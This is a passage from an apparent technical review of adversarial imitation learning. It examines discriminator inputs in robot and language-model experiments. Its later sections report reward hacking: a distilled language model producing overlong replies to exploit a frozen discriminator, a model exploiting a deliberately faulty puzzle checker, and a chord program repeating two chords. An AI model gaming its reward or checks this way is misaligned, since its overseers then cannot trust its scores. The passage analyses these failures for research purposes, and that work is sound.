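Merel and colleagues had similar trouble with a simulated humanoid that had 56 joint angles to control. They wanted it to walk like a person but had less than 30 seconds of motion capture. At first the discriminator received all the policy's inputs: the joint angles, the joint velocities and the velocity of the whole body. The arms, and to a lesser extent the legs, were unnaturally jerky. The recordings were noisy, and some of the recorded movements were physically impossible for the simulated body. Merel and colleagues also suspected that small errors in each joint added up between the torso and the hands.

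They then gave the discriminator only the body's velocity and rotation, measured from the pelvis, and the vectors from the pelvis to the hands, feet and head. The walk looked far better. Joint angles no longer directly affected the reward, but anatomy still limited them. For example, the distance from pelvis to foot largely determines how far the knee bends.

Coupling of this kind could plausibly explain the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Merel and colleagues changed the policy's inputs and added new sensors at the same time, and they judged the results by eye. The experiment does show that a policy can imitate a feature poorly even when that feature is among the discriminator's inputs. In the first version, those inputs included the joint angles, but the arms still jerked.

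### A backflip learned from the trunk alone

Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, withheld much more from the discriminator. They taught Solo 8, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to leap, stand on its hind legs and do backflips. A person demonstrated each movement by carrying the unpowered robot through the air. Nobody moved its legs, so the recordings contained only the trunk's velocity, rotation, tilt and height. Their method, WASABI, uses a Wasserstein critic as the discriminator.

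To test the effect of the missing leg data, Li and colleagues also trained simulated experts on hand-written rewards and recorded their whole bodies. They trained imitators with either trunk data alone or the full configuration, and scored them on the rewards used to train the experts. They repeated the comparison with AMP's least-squares discriminator. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

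| Task and discriminator | Trunk only | Full configuration | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-up, WASABI | 1.54 ± 0.51 | 1.68 ± 0.51 | 2.24 ± 0.05 |
| Stand-up, least squares | 1.07 ± 0.50 | 0.44 ± 0.14 | |
| Backflip, WASABI | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 0.77 ± 0.04 |
| Backflip, least squares | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | |

Trunk data alone did better in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, stand-up with WASABI, the difference was much smaller than the spread between runs. Li and colleagues suggest that fewer inputs may keep the discriminator from becoming too strong, which would fit the block-stacking result.

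However, the two versions were tuned separately. In the WASABI backflip runs, the imitation reward had a weight of 4.0 with trunk data and 0.8 with full data. The robot trained with trunk data therefore had an imitation reward five times as strong relative to its other reward terms, which could explain its higher score even if the missing inputs had no effect.

The more important limitation is that a robot could flail its legs and still score well on either the stand-up or the backflip. The stand-up score adds up the trunk's pitch, its height and a bonus for keeping the front feet off the ground. The backflip score is the angle the robot turns through in the air, awarded when it lands.

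Every version also had penalties for abrupt changes in the motor commands, for joint acceleration and for torque, and smaller penalties for rolling, turning and drifting sideways. These penalties favour smooth, economical leg movements, whatever the discriminator receives. The supplement tests different lengths of observation window but reports no run without the penalties, so we can't tell how the legs would have moved under the discriminator reward alone.

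The settings for the real robot suggest that the penalties mattered. For the leap, Li and colleagues multiplied the joint-acceleration penalty by 20 and cut the weight of the imitation reward from 8.0 to 0.1. That made the penalty 1,600 times as strong relative to imitation as in simulation. The same ratio rose 200-fold for the backflip. They made these changes to get stable joint movements, which they apparently didn't expect trunk imitation to provide.

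The movements of the trunk and legs must be coupled to some extent, because the robot can move its trunk only by using its legs. A robot whose trunk completes a backflip has pushed off the ground hard enough and at about the right time. But many leg postures could produce the same push, and the experiment doesn't show whether the robot's postures resembled the expert's. Li and colleagues had the data to check this in simulation, since the full-configuration discriminator already received the experts' joint movements.

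Leaving the legs out also helps a robot learn from recordings of a robot with a different body. ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, learned the backflip in simulation from Solo 8's recordings, after Li and colleagues added 25 centimetres to the recorded heights. A discriminator that compared the joints would probably have worked less well, because the two robots' bodies are so different.

### Inputs whose removal did harm

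*AMP*'s discriminator normally receives joint velocities as well as two successive poses. When the researchers removed the velocities, a character being trained to roll tended to lie on the ground in a fixed pose.

The discriminator could still have detected the problem without the velocities, because a character that lies still produces two identical poses in a row and a rolling person doesn't. Speed was therefore still measured, so this wasn't drift in an unmeasured dimension. The discriminator made poor use of the information it had. The character also tended to do something easier when the velocities were included, sometimes shuffling forwards to avoid falling while learning a front flip. Removing the velocities may have made an existing problem worse.

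A discriminator that receives only one moment at a time has less information for telling the agent from the expert. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) applies GAIL to Klask, a table game in which players hit a ball with magnetic pegs. The discriminator could tell the agent from the expert only 55–60% of the time, not much better than guessing, yet the agent played badly. We would expect this if the agent matched the expert's individual moments and neglected how they fit together. But the researchers also froze the discriminator at times, depending on its accuracy, which may have kept the accuracy low. They don't claim to have found the cause of the poor play, and they leave giving the discriminator a longer history to future work.

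Merel and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their humanoid to get up from the floor. The character learned to get up in many runs, but in some of them it then fell over and got up again, in a loop. The discriminator had no record of whether the character had already stood up, but a longer history wouldn't necessarily have stopped the loop. The clips showed people getting up, so an agent that spends most of its time getting up may match them better than one that gets up once and stays standing.

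Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of removing inputs, in *ADP*. They trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, to walk at a commanded speed and recover from shoves. Over a window of eight time steps, their discriminator receives the velocity of the body's centre of mass, its angular momentum, the forces on the feet and an on/off contact indicator for each foot, but almost nothing about individual joints. The reference data come from a simplified physical model that treats the robot as a single rigid body. Separate rewards cover the task and general regularisation.

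Lee and colleagues removed some of these inputs one at a time and pushed the robot from four directions, changing its velocity by 3 metres per second. They also trained a version of AMP whose discriminator received joint and limb motion, and a version with no discriminator.

| Version | Pushes survived | Recovery time | Distance from reference | Estimated distance without falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
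| All ADP inputs | 91.4% | 2.48 s | 1.13 | 0.77 |
| No contact forces | 82.0% | 3.32 s | 1.51 | 0.74 |
| No angular momentum | 45.3% | 6.74 s | 3.04 | 0.67 |
| No contact indicators | 30.5% | 8.82 s | 3.82 | 1.13 |
| Joint motion instead (AMP) | 73.4% | 4.76 s | | |
| No discriminator | 5.5% | 10.52 s | | |

The distance column is unusually relevant because it compares the robot's movement after a push with the reference data on all the physical features, including the one withheld from the discriminator. At first sight, withholding a feature takes the robot much further from the expert.

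But Lee and colleagues gave every fall a distance of 5, so versions that fell more often necessarily had larger averages. The last column removes the falls. For example, without angular momentum the robot fell after 54.7% of pushes, which contributes 0.547 × 5 = 2.74 to the average of 3.04. That leaves 0.30 for the 45.3% of pushes it survived, or about 0.67 per push. This assumes that the fall rate and the average distance come from the same set of pushes.

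On this estimate, the robots that stayed upright without the momentum input were no further from the reference than those with every input. Removing the contact indicators was the only change that increased the distance. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the robots that strayed furthest probably fell and were left out of the estimate. The distance also combines all the features, so the match on momentum could have worsened while the match on another feature improved. Still, most of the apparent drift in the published column comes from robots falling over.

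The falls are harder to explain than the table suggests. Removing the contact indicators did the most damage, yet the discriminator could still get most of the same information from the contact forces, since a foot that is pressing on the ground is touching it. The on/off indicators may have been easier for the discriminator to use.

The results may also be fragile. Lee and colleagues kept the reward weights fixed when they removed inputs, so those weights may have suited the full version best. Changing only the window length from eight steps to four or sixteen cut survival from 91.4% to 49.2% and 33.6%, respectively. If such a small change can roughly halve survival, retraining might also change it a lot, and the table doesn't show the spread between training runs. The percentages all fit a total of 128 pushes. If that was the total, the contact forces made a difference of only 12 pushes,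 which could easily be chance.

The AMP version is better evidence of coupling. Its discriminator received no momentum or contact forces, but the robot survived 73.4% of pushes, compared with 5.5% without a discriminator. Matching the joint motion evidently also produced much of the balance, though not all of it. After one sideways push, the AMP robot regained its speed but kept rocking by 10 to 15 degrees for almost two seconds, while the ADP robot settled to within 3 degrees in at most 1.5 seconds.

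Momentum and contact may not explain all of the remaining gap between AMP and ADP. Both used the same reference trajectories, so the gap does not come from the reference data. But ADP's discriminator also received the commanded speed and the robot's current deviation from it, and Lee and colleagues list neither among AMP's inputs. Because the reference trajectories stay close to the commanded speed, ADP's discriminator could directly reward a robot for returning to that speed. Two of the recovery measures depend on the robot doing so.

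ADP also leaves the naturalness of joint motion unmeasured. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't explicitly enforce natural joint motion, and they suggest combining the two kinds of discriminator. They don't compare the ADP robot's joint movements with any reference, so nobody knows how much less natural its motion became, if at all, as it became so hard to knock over.

### Leaving the arm out of the imitation

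In *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators*, Das, Byrd and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back to push a child's shopping cart. They hid the arm from the discriminator because only the leg movements in the demonstrations were worth imitating. The demonstrations came from an earlier policy that had learned to walk over rough ground but had never pushed a cart.

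Das and colleagues gave the discriminator only the trunk's rotation and the positions and velocities of the leg joints. They compared this "partial AMP" with a version that imitated the whole body and a version with no imitation at all. They trained all three in one simulator, IsaacLab, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, whose physics differs slightly.

| Version | Survival, IsaacLab | Survival, MuJoCo | Gripper position error, MuJoCo |
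|---|---|---|---|
| Legs and trunk imitated | 99.9% | 94.4% | 0.082 |
| Whole body imitated | 97.2% | 31.6% | 0.251 |
| Nothing imitated | 96.8% | 63.6% | 0.150 |

Hiding the arm from the discriminator clearly helped. The robot that imitated the whole body often kept its arm close to its trunk, as in the recordings, and the gripper then slipped off the handle.

The task reward had terms for the position and orientation of the gripper, so the arm's behaviour affected the reward even though the discriminator received nothing about it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that behaviour turns out well when no reward measures it. It supports the narrower point that a discriminator shouldn't receive features for which the demonstrations are bad examples.

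The robot trained without imitation is more informative about neglect. Its gait affected the reward only through the task terms, such as penalties for jerky movements and slipping feet. It typically learned to bound, whereas the partial AMP robot trotted. Bounding seemed harmless in the training simulator, where the robot followed the commanded speed slightly better than the trotting one. When the simulator changed, the bounding robot lost its grip or its footing much more often. An unmeasured difference in gait may therefore do no visible harm until conditions change. But this robot learned from scratch and had never trotted, so it didn't drift away from an earlier gait.

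### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments demonstrates drift, because none withholds a feature from the discriminator and then compares that same feature, on its own, with the expert's. The field is large, so another study may have done this. The evidence for coupling is indirect, and is strongest for the walker's torques and the AMP robot's ability to recover from a push.

Diwan and colleagues compared their AMP character's jerk with that of the recordings, but they didn't complete the experiment by training a second character whose discriminator received enough successive poses to work out the jerk.

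The backflipping robot would be a good subject for the full experiment. Its simulated experts already have complete recordings, and its knees are easy to measure. The researchers would first clone the expert, so that the knees start out roughly right and there is something to lose. They would then continue training with three versions of the reward:

- The discriminator receives both trunk and leg data, and the penalties on joint movement stay in place.
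- The discriminator receives only trunk data, and the penalties stay in place.
- The discriminator receives only trunk data, and there are no penalties.

In the second and third versions, dummy values would replace the leg data, drawn from the same pool for both expert and agent. The discriminator would then have the same number of inputs in each version, and the dummy values wouldn't help it tell the two apart. Each version would need the same amount of tuning and several training runs. The trunk would also have to match the expert about equally well in all three, since otherwise poor knee motion might just reflect poor learning overall.

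The table gives invented results for the average difference in knee angle between robot and expert, starting from 5 degrees.

| Trunk and legs, penalties | Trunk only, penalties | Trunk only, no penalties | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 6° | 6° | Matching the trunk also fixes the knees (coupling) |
| 5° | 6° | 25° | The penalties were holding the knees in place |
| 5° | 25° | 25° | The robot neglects its knees despite the penalties |

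WASABI's published results are compatible with all three rows. If the knee motion did get worse, a further run could add a small reward for matching the expert's knee angles. The cause was drift if the knees then recovered and the trunk still matched as well as before, or displacement if the trunk match got worse.

This experiment is best repeated for several features, chosen before training starts. Knees may be unusually easy to neglect on a robot whose feet can reach the same spot with the knee bent either way, and a result for knees alone would be weak evidence about torque, noise or motor wear.

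## Experiments in which the discriminator is misled

Including a feature in the discriminator's inputs doesn't guarantee that the feature affects the reward. Suppose the restaurant robot's builders add a camera that gives the discriminator pictures of the tray. They filmed the waiters in the evening under yellow lamps, but they train the robot in daylight. The colour of the light separates the waiters from the robot perfectly, so the discriminator can tell them apart without learning anything about spilled wine. The robot's score is low whether or not it spills, so the reward still doesn't measure spilling, even though the pictures show every spill.

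The agent may also exploit the discriminator's errors. Experiments with robot arms, language models and a music program have produced both failures.

### Memorised blocks

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to lift, stack and insert objects. People steered the arms by remote control to record 100 demonstrations of each task. The discriminator received single camera images. For evaluation only, the arm scored one point for every step in which the task was solved, up to 200.

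One test added two blocks irrelevant to the task. A GAIL agent could lift the red block when it was the only one present, but mostly failed when the other two were added. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations and attributing any other arrangement to the agent.

Two further tests support this explanation. Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use the positions to identify the agent. The agent then did much better, although the evaluation still used new positions. The researchers also recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. The GAIL discriminator's output approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 for the new ones, which means it classified a person's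 successful lifts as the agent's.

To see what a completely misled discriminator would do, they replaced it with a fixed rule that gave every demonstration image a reward of 1 and every agent image 0. The agent scored less than 5 with the extra blocks present, but without them it still reached about half the score of their own method. It learned something because the reinforcement learning algorithm also trained on the stored demonstrations, which presumably taught it to value states that looked like them. Constant rewards produced similar partial successes in the grid worlds.

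This problem gets worse as the agent improves. Early in training, the expert's images show a raised block and the agent's don't, so the discriminator can use the block to separate them. Once the agent also lifts the block, the discriminator has to rely on the remaining differences. Ending each training episode soon after the agent appears to succeed partly remedies this by keeping successes rare in the agent's data. Żołna and colleagues call this actor early stopping.

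### Training a discriminator to forget

Their main remedy, TRAIL, uses images in which only irrelevant differences can separate the expert from the agent. The first ten frames of an episode usually qualify, because the arm has barely started the task. Let G be the usual training objective, which is high when the discriminator classifies well. TRAIL's discriminator maximises

G(expert, agent) − [accuracy ≥ ½] × G(early expert, early agent),

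where the square bracket equals 1 if the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. While the bracket is 1, training rewards the discriminator for getting the early frames *wrong*, so it unlearns whatever it was using to separate them. Once its accuracy falls below one half, the second term disappears. The designer doesn't have to list the irrelevant features or even know what they are.

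The table gives approximate scores for lifting. Each is the best result in the first 12 hours of training, averaged over several runs. Both methods use early stopping. "Altered images" means the discriminator's training images had random changes in brightness, cropping, rotation and noise.

| Task | GAIL, altered images | TRAIL, altered images | GAIL, original images | TRAIL, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
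| Lift | 165 | 155 | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with two extra blocks | 30 | 180 | 5 | 10 |

With altered images, TRAIL had a very large advantage on the harder task, but without them it scored only 10, so the constraint alone couldn't solve the problem. TRAIL also worked when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, a change that made GAIL perform worse. In four other tests of lifting, stacking and insertion, TRAIL reached the expert's level every time, and GAIL with early stopping did worse in all four.

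The method depends on the choice of early frames. The constraint would not cover an irrelevant difference that appears only later, such as a shadow under a raised block. It could also remove a relevant difference. If the waiters already hold their trays level in the first ten frames and the robot doesn't, TRAIL would train the discriminator not to use tilt. Żołna and colleagues found that 1 to 20 early frames worked well and that performance gradually fell with more, perhaps because the later frames contained some of the task.

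Danfei Xu and Misha Denil took another approach in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019). The ordinary discriminator treats everything the agent does as a negative example, including its successes. Xu and Denil instead treat the agent's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of the agent's steps is as good as the expert's, the method subtracts that share from the negative examples. In the notation used earlier, the ideal output becomes

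D = η × p_expert / p_agent,

which is the probability that a given agent step belongs to the successful share. For an agent that matches the expert perfectly, η is 1 and D is 1 everywhere, instead of 0.5. The discriminator then gains nothing by searching for a trivial difference between two equally good performances. The weakness is that nobody knows η during training, so the designer has to guess it.

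*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) later proposed penalising a discriminator for relying on features whose link to expert behaviour changes with the circumstances. If the restaurant's builders had filmed some waiters at noon, yellow light would separate the evening waiters from the robot but not the noon ones, and the penalty would discourage the discriminator from using it. The penalty could not do this if they had filmed everyone in the evening, because there would be no noon footage to compare. The main tests used a two-dimensional problem and simulated walking robots, so they provide little evidence about how the method would work on camera images.

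### Broken code that looks right

Text gives a discriminator even more irrelevant differences to use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, warn that a discriminator trained on raw text may rely on wordiness, vocabulary or formatting. Whereas TRAIL changes the training objective, they address the problem through the feature map. For story writing, for example, their discriminator receives a compressed description of each story instead of the story itself.

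One of their experiments trained a language model to repair faulty Python programs. The discriminator compared its repairs with those of human programmers. It received the problem statement, the faulty program and the proposed repair, but not the model's reasoning. Damani and colleagues also ran every repair through a set of tests, and compared three versions of the reward:

- With the tests alone, the model fixed many more bugs but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, although its instructions told it not to.
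- With the discriminator alone, it made small edits like a human programmer's, but its success rate didn't improve.
- With the two rewards multiplied together, its success rate rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small.

The version with only the discriminator is an unusually clear case of a reward that hardly depends on a relevant feature of the input. That feature is correctness, which the problem statement and the proposed code together determine. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which show the size of an edit directly but correctness only implicitly. A discriminator that could judge correctness would have worked as a second set of tests and raised the success rate.

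The discriminator was a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model it was training, so a more capable one might do better. But the experiment shows that a discriminator may not measure everything important, even when it is given the complete behaviour.

### A frozen discriminator and very long replies

Companies often want a small language model, the *student*, to imitate a large one, the *teacher*. When only the teacher's replies are available, the usual method is to train the student to copy them. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a discriminator. Its method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), trains the discriminator to score the teacher's reply higher than the student's reply to the same prompt. The student's reward is the score of its own reply.

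The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On all four sets of test prompts, another model, GPT-4o, scored students trained with GAD higher than those trained by copying. On the main set, the largest student scored 52.1 when trained with GAD and 50.6 when trained by copying, while the teacher scored 51.7. Human raters also preferred the replies of GAD-trained students in most comparisons.

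Chi and colleagues tested whether the discriminator had to keep learning by training another student with a frozen discriminator. They trained the student to copy the teacher for one pass through the data, then held it fixed while the discriminator trained on its replies for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to write replies of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words) that no longer resembled the teacher's. The teacher's replies on the main test set averaged 329 tokens. Chi and colleagues report no such failure with the discriminator that kept learning alongside the student.

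GAD gives one score for the whole reply, so survival bias doesn't explain the long replies. Extra words raise the score only if the discriminator happens to prefer them. A plausible explanation is that the frozen discriminator had hardly ever received a 1,300-token reply from either the teacher or the student. The student had already learned to write at about the teacher's length, so the discriminator had not been trained to score such replies low. A slight preference for longer replies would have been harmless on that data, but nothing corrected it once the student began to optimise for it. Nobody tested this explanation directly, for instance by training the discriminator on a few thousand overlong replies before freezing it.

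The result is persuasive evidence that a frozen discriminator can be exploited, but much weaker evidence that a co-trained one can't be. Chi and colleagues describe GAD as stable over thousands of steps, but the whole run was about 2,400 steps. Roughly a third of those were warm-up, so the discriminator served as the reward for about 1,600 steps, which is still more than five times as long as the frozen version lasted.

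Reply length was also the main sign of exploitation. Chi and colleagues don't report quality scores for the student with the frozen discriminator, and they didn't look for subtler forms of exploitation, such as confident tone or decorative formatting. For each student, they evaluated the saved version with the highest GPT-4o score among those with acceptable reply lengths. A version with very long replies would therefore have been excluded before the final comparison.

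Even the selected students wrote more than the teacher did. The table gives average lengths in tokens for the largest student.

| Test prompts | Teacher | Student before training | Student trained by copying | Student trained with GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS (main set) | 329 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Dolly | 149 | 202 | 151 | 263 |
| SelfInst | 189 | 252 | 200 | 284 |
| Vicuna | 379 | 475 | 403 | 500 |

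All five students trained with GAD wrote longer replies than the teacher on all four sets. Chi and colleagues say that GAD preserves the student's original length, but on the main set this student's replies grew by more than a third, moving further from the teacher's length.

A discriminator that matched length well would have pulled these averages towards the teacher's, since it received the complete replies. Perhaps it relied on other differences, or perhaps the students were exploiting a mild version of the same preference. Selecting versions by GPT-4o score could also have increased the length, if GPT-4o favours longer replies. Raters liked the result, so the extra length may not have done much harm, but the students still differed measurably from the teacher even with a co-trained discriminator.

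When Chi and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter discriminator of their smallest student with a 7-billion-parameter one, the student's score on the main set fell from 48.9 to 47.8. Starting the adversarial phase with an untrained discriminator did more harm, and the 7-billion-parameter student scored slightly below the one trained by copying. The discriminator has to be informative about the student's current mistakes, and neither size nor co-training guarantees that.

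### What a co-trained discriminator forgets

GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's latest replies. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, point out that it can therefore forget mistakes the student has stopped making. In their example, a student switches from making up facts to refusing to answer. The discriminator's new training data are then mostly refusals, so it is rarely trained to penalise invented facts, and the student may start making up facts again.

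To remedy this, they keep the last 4,096 comparisons between teacher and student replies and draw half of each discriminator training batch from this store. The student still learns only from its new replies. *AMP* and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* had trained their discriminators on stored behaviour years earlier, but this paper explicitly compares training with and without storage.

In one pair of runs, Ma and colleagues measured before each of 748 updates how often the discriminator scored the teacher's reply above the student's. In the run without stored replies, this accuracy fell below 50% six times, meaning that the student's replies outscored the teacher's more often than not, and its low was 41%. In the run with stored replies, it fell below 50% once, to 46%. Some of these dips may have been brief exploitation of the discriminator that the next updates corrected, but they could also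 have been real improvements by the student or the result of an unlucky batch of prompts.

Storage also improved the quality scores by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the student and the judge. Scores were higher with storage in all 24 combinations of two students, three judges and four test sets, though these overlap too much to count as 24 separate confirmations. Ma and colleagues didn't test whether storage prevents exploitation, and they report no reply lengths. The store covers only about 16 steps of training, so it protects the discriminator against short-term forgetting but not against forgetting what the student did hundreds of steps earlier.

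In these runs, the discriminator's average accuracy at distinguishing student from teacher was 89% without storage and 90% with it, so the student was still far from the perfect match that the theory describes. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the remaining difference is one of quality or a formatting habit that nobody cares about, as in the case of the memorised blocks.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, apply a related method to simulated robots. Their teacher, a network trained on demonstrations, also serves as the discriminator. They argue that training it alongside the student lets it track the boundary between expert and student as the student's behaviour changes, whereas a frozen teacher would score that behaviour unreliably. But the learned reward may still be wrong far from the demonstrations, so the teacher also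 suggests an action in each state the student visits, and the student has to stay close to that action. The combination worked better than the reward alone, which suggests that even a co-trained discriminator benefits from a second signal.

Co-training can't fix poor demonstrations. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated walker on recordings from an almost incompetent expert with an average score of 265. Their method scored 99, well below the 247 and 218 of two methods that copied the recordings. They say the discriminator couldn't extract a meaningful reward from such data. When the expert scored 1,966 or more, their method easily beat both.

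### Two chords over and over

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator to prevent reward hacking, whereas the student in the GAD experiment exploited the discriminator. The program in the paper plays chords to accompany a live melody and has to choose each chord before the next note is played.

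The program was first trained to copy chords from a collection of songs, then improved by reinforcement learning. The task reward came from other networks that scored how well the chords fitted the melody. Fixed rules penalised long silences, early endings, malformed output and playing the same chord more than four times in a row. Programs trained this way learned to repeat a few safe chords. One musician complained that such a program "just keeps giving me the same two chords". Alternating between two chords wouldn't trigger the repetition penalty.

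Wu and colleagues then added a discriminator that compares the program's chord sequences with those in the songs. They measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity by the Vendi Score, which roughly counts the distinct progressions in a set of pieces. They took both measurements on songs held back from training and on Wikifonia, a separate collection the program had never trained on.

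| Version | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Measured against the original chords, the discriminator restored most of the lost diversity on the test songs and all of it on Wikifonia. Copying alone gave even more diversity, but many of its chords clashed with the melody. Across three training runs, average diversity on the test songs was 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, a gap several times the spread between runs. Harmony also rose, from 0.477 to 0.497, but this gain is much less certain because the spread was 0.017. With a different reinforcement learning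 algorithm, the discriminator also raised diversity, from 16.9 to 26.6.

The diversity measure isn't fully independent of training, because it uses a network that also supplied part of the task reward. But both versions trained on that reward, so this is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the programs, without knowing which was which. They gave the one with the discriminator the highest average rating for how well it matched their melody, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. It significantly outscored ReaLchords, an earlier system, on the last two. But Wu and colleagues had trained ReaLchords on only one of their three song collections, and without a bonus for varied output. The musicians never played the version that was identical except for having no discriminator, so we can't tell from their ratings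 how much of the improvement came from the discriminator.

The discriminator also failed to prevent one kind of exploitation. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the program produced malformed sequences that earned reward but weren't valid music. Restoring only the penalty for malformed output mostly fixed this. Doubling the discriminator's weight reduced harmony on the test songs from 0.497 to 0.456 without increasing diversity. The discriminator received the chords but not the melody, so a stronger reward for realistic chords made the program somewhat worse at fitting them to what the musician was playing.

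Adding the melody to the discriminator's inputs made the results worse, with diversity falling to 23.5 and harmony to 0.467. Wu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator memorised particular pairs of melody and chords, much as the robot's discriminator had memorised blocks.

### Why a discriminator can cause or cure exploitation

Suppose musicians use a two-chord loop in 5% of their pieces and a varied progression in the rest, and the task reward is 0.9 for the loop and 0.8 for the varied progression. A program trained on that reward alone will always play the loop.

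An ideal co-trained discriminator would add the reward −log(1 − D). While the program plays the loop in 80% of its pieces, D is 0.05/0.85 = 0.06 for the loop and 0.95/1.15 = 0.83 for a varied progression. The total rewards are then 0.96 for the loop and 2.55 for the varied progression, so training moves the program towards variety. As the loop becomes rarer, its D rises, and the totals become equal when the loop makes up about 6% of the program's pieces, close to the musicians' 5%.

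If we next freeze the discriminator while the program is still at 80%, it will keep giving the loop a low reward, because it has learned that loops are typical of the program. But it has not been trained on sequences that neither the musicians nor the program had played. If it happens to give a meaningless sequence a D of 0.95, that sequence earns 3.0 from the discriminator alone, which is more than the total reward for any other sequence, even if its task reward is zero. Only further training of the discriminator would lower that score.

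The frozen discriminator in the language experiment was in this position. It was also almost the only source of reward, apart from a weak penalty for departing from the starting model, so a reply that misled this one network could earn a high reward. In the music experiment, a sequence also had to score well on the task reward. Repetitive chords fitted the melody but didn't resemble the songs, and realistic chords lost task reward if they clashed with the melody. The malformed sequences apparently scored well enough on both rewards, so a fixed rule was still necessary.

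Wu and colleagues trained the music discriminator alongside the program but updated it only occasionally, to keep it from getting too far ahead. They updated it only when the program's recent discriminator rewards averaged more than 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. After a short warm-up, they updated it 27 times in 800 rounds. This was evidently enough to prevent the repetitive chords from coming back.

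Co-training also has a drawback, as the robot arm experiments showed. Each update that removes an exploit can also lead the discriminator to rely on an irrelevant difference between the agent's data and the expert's, and this becomes more likely as the agent improves. A frozen discriminator avoids this problem because it doesn't change in response to the agent's progress. The update rate is therefore a compromise, and the best rate probably depends on how many irrelevant differences the inputs contain.

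Damani and colleagues tested the same kind of remedy on a language model that solved number puzzles, using a deliberately faulty checker that accepted some wrong solutions. When trained on the checker alone, the model learned to exploit the fault. When they multiplied the checker's output by that of a co-trained discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with very little exploitation, because a solution now had to pass the checker and also look like a human demonstration. This works only if cheating differs from the demonstrations in the features the discriminator receives. If some of the human solvers had cheated in the same way, the discriminator would have rewarded the model for cheating too.

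The language and music experiments differ in two respects. The language discriminator was frozen and was nearly the only source of reward, while the music discriminator was updated and combined with a task reward. Repeating the music experiment with a discriminator that stays frozen after its warm-up could separate the two effects. If the chords stayed varied and valid, the task reward and the rules would explain most of the original result. If the program found a new kind of nonsense that every network scored highly, the updates would be the main explanation.

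## What robot and simulation builders add to the discriminator reward

Teams that build robots usually combine the discriminator reward with a task reward, and many also penalise high torques, slipping feet and collisions. A team may add such a penalty because the discriminator neglects unmeasured behaviour, out of habit, to protect the motors or to speed up training. To tell these reasons apart, we need a training run without the penalty or a statement from the team about why they added it.

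### A substitute for thirteen hand-written terms

In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) proposed dropping most hand-written reward terms. They trained the A1, a four-legged robot, to follow commands for speed and turning. Their discriminator learned from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German shepherd. The reward was 0.65 times AMP's style reward plus 0.35 times a task reward for obeying the commands, with no penalty for torque, energy or slipping.

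Escontrela and colleagues compared this robot with two others in simulation. One had only the task reward and learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, which they considered too violent to try on real hardware. The other had 13 hand-written style terms from an earlier system, most of them penalties for behaviour that a simple speed reward tends to produce. The robot with the discriminator followed the speed commands and had a lower *cost of transport* (power divided by weight times speed) than either of the others.

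This is good evidence of coupling. The discriminator's inputs included joint angles and velocities but no torques. It could detect the vibration directly, and a robot that stopped vibrating would also need less torque. But the result covers only energy use, and a robot can walk efficiently while still letting its feet slip or pushing a joint to its limit.

### Five reward functions compared

Later systems kept AMP's formula but brought back many of the hand-written terms. AHC, the humanoid controller in *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning*, walks over uneven ground and gets up after falls. *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained humanoids to box each other. *SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) taught a humanoid to trap, dribble and shoot a football, and *Humanoid Dodgeball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught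 two models of humanoid to dodge thrown balls.

| System | Discriminator's inputs | Weight of discriminator reward | Task rewards and their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escontrela and colleagues | Joint angles and velocities, foot positions, trunk velocity and rotation rate, over two steps | 0.65 | Speed and turning, 0.35 together |
| AHC, walking | 20 joint positions over five steps | 5 | Speed 2, turning 2, long strides 1 |
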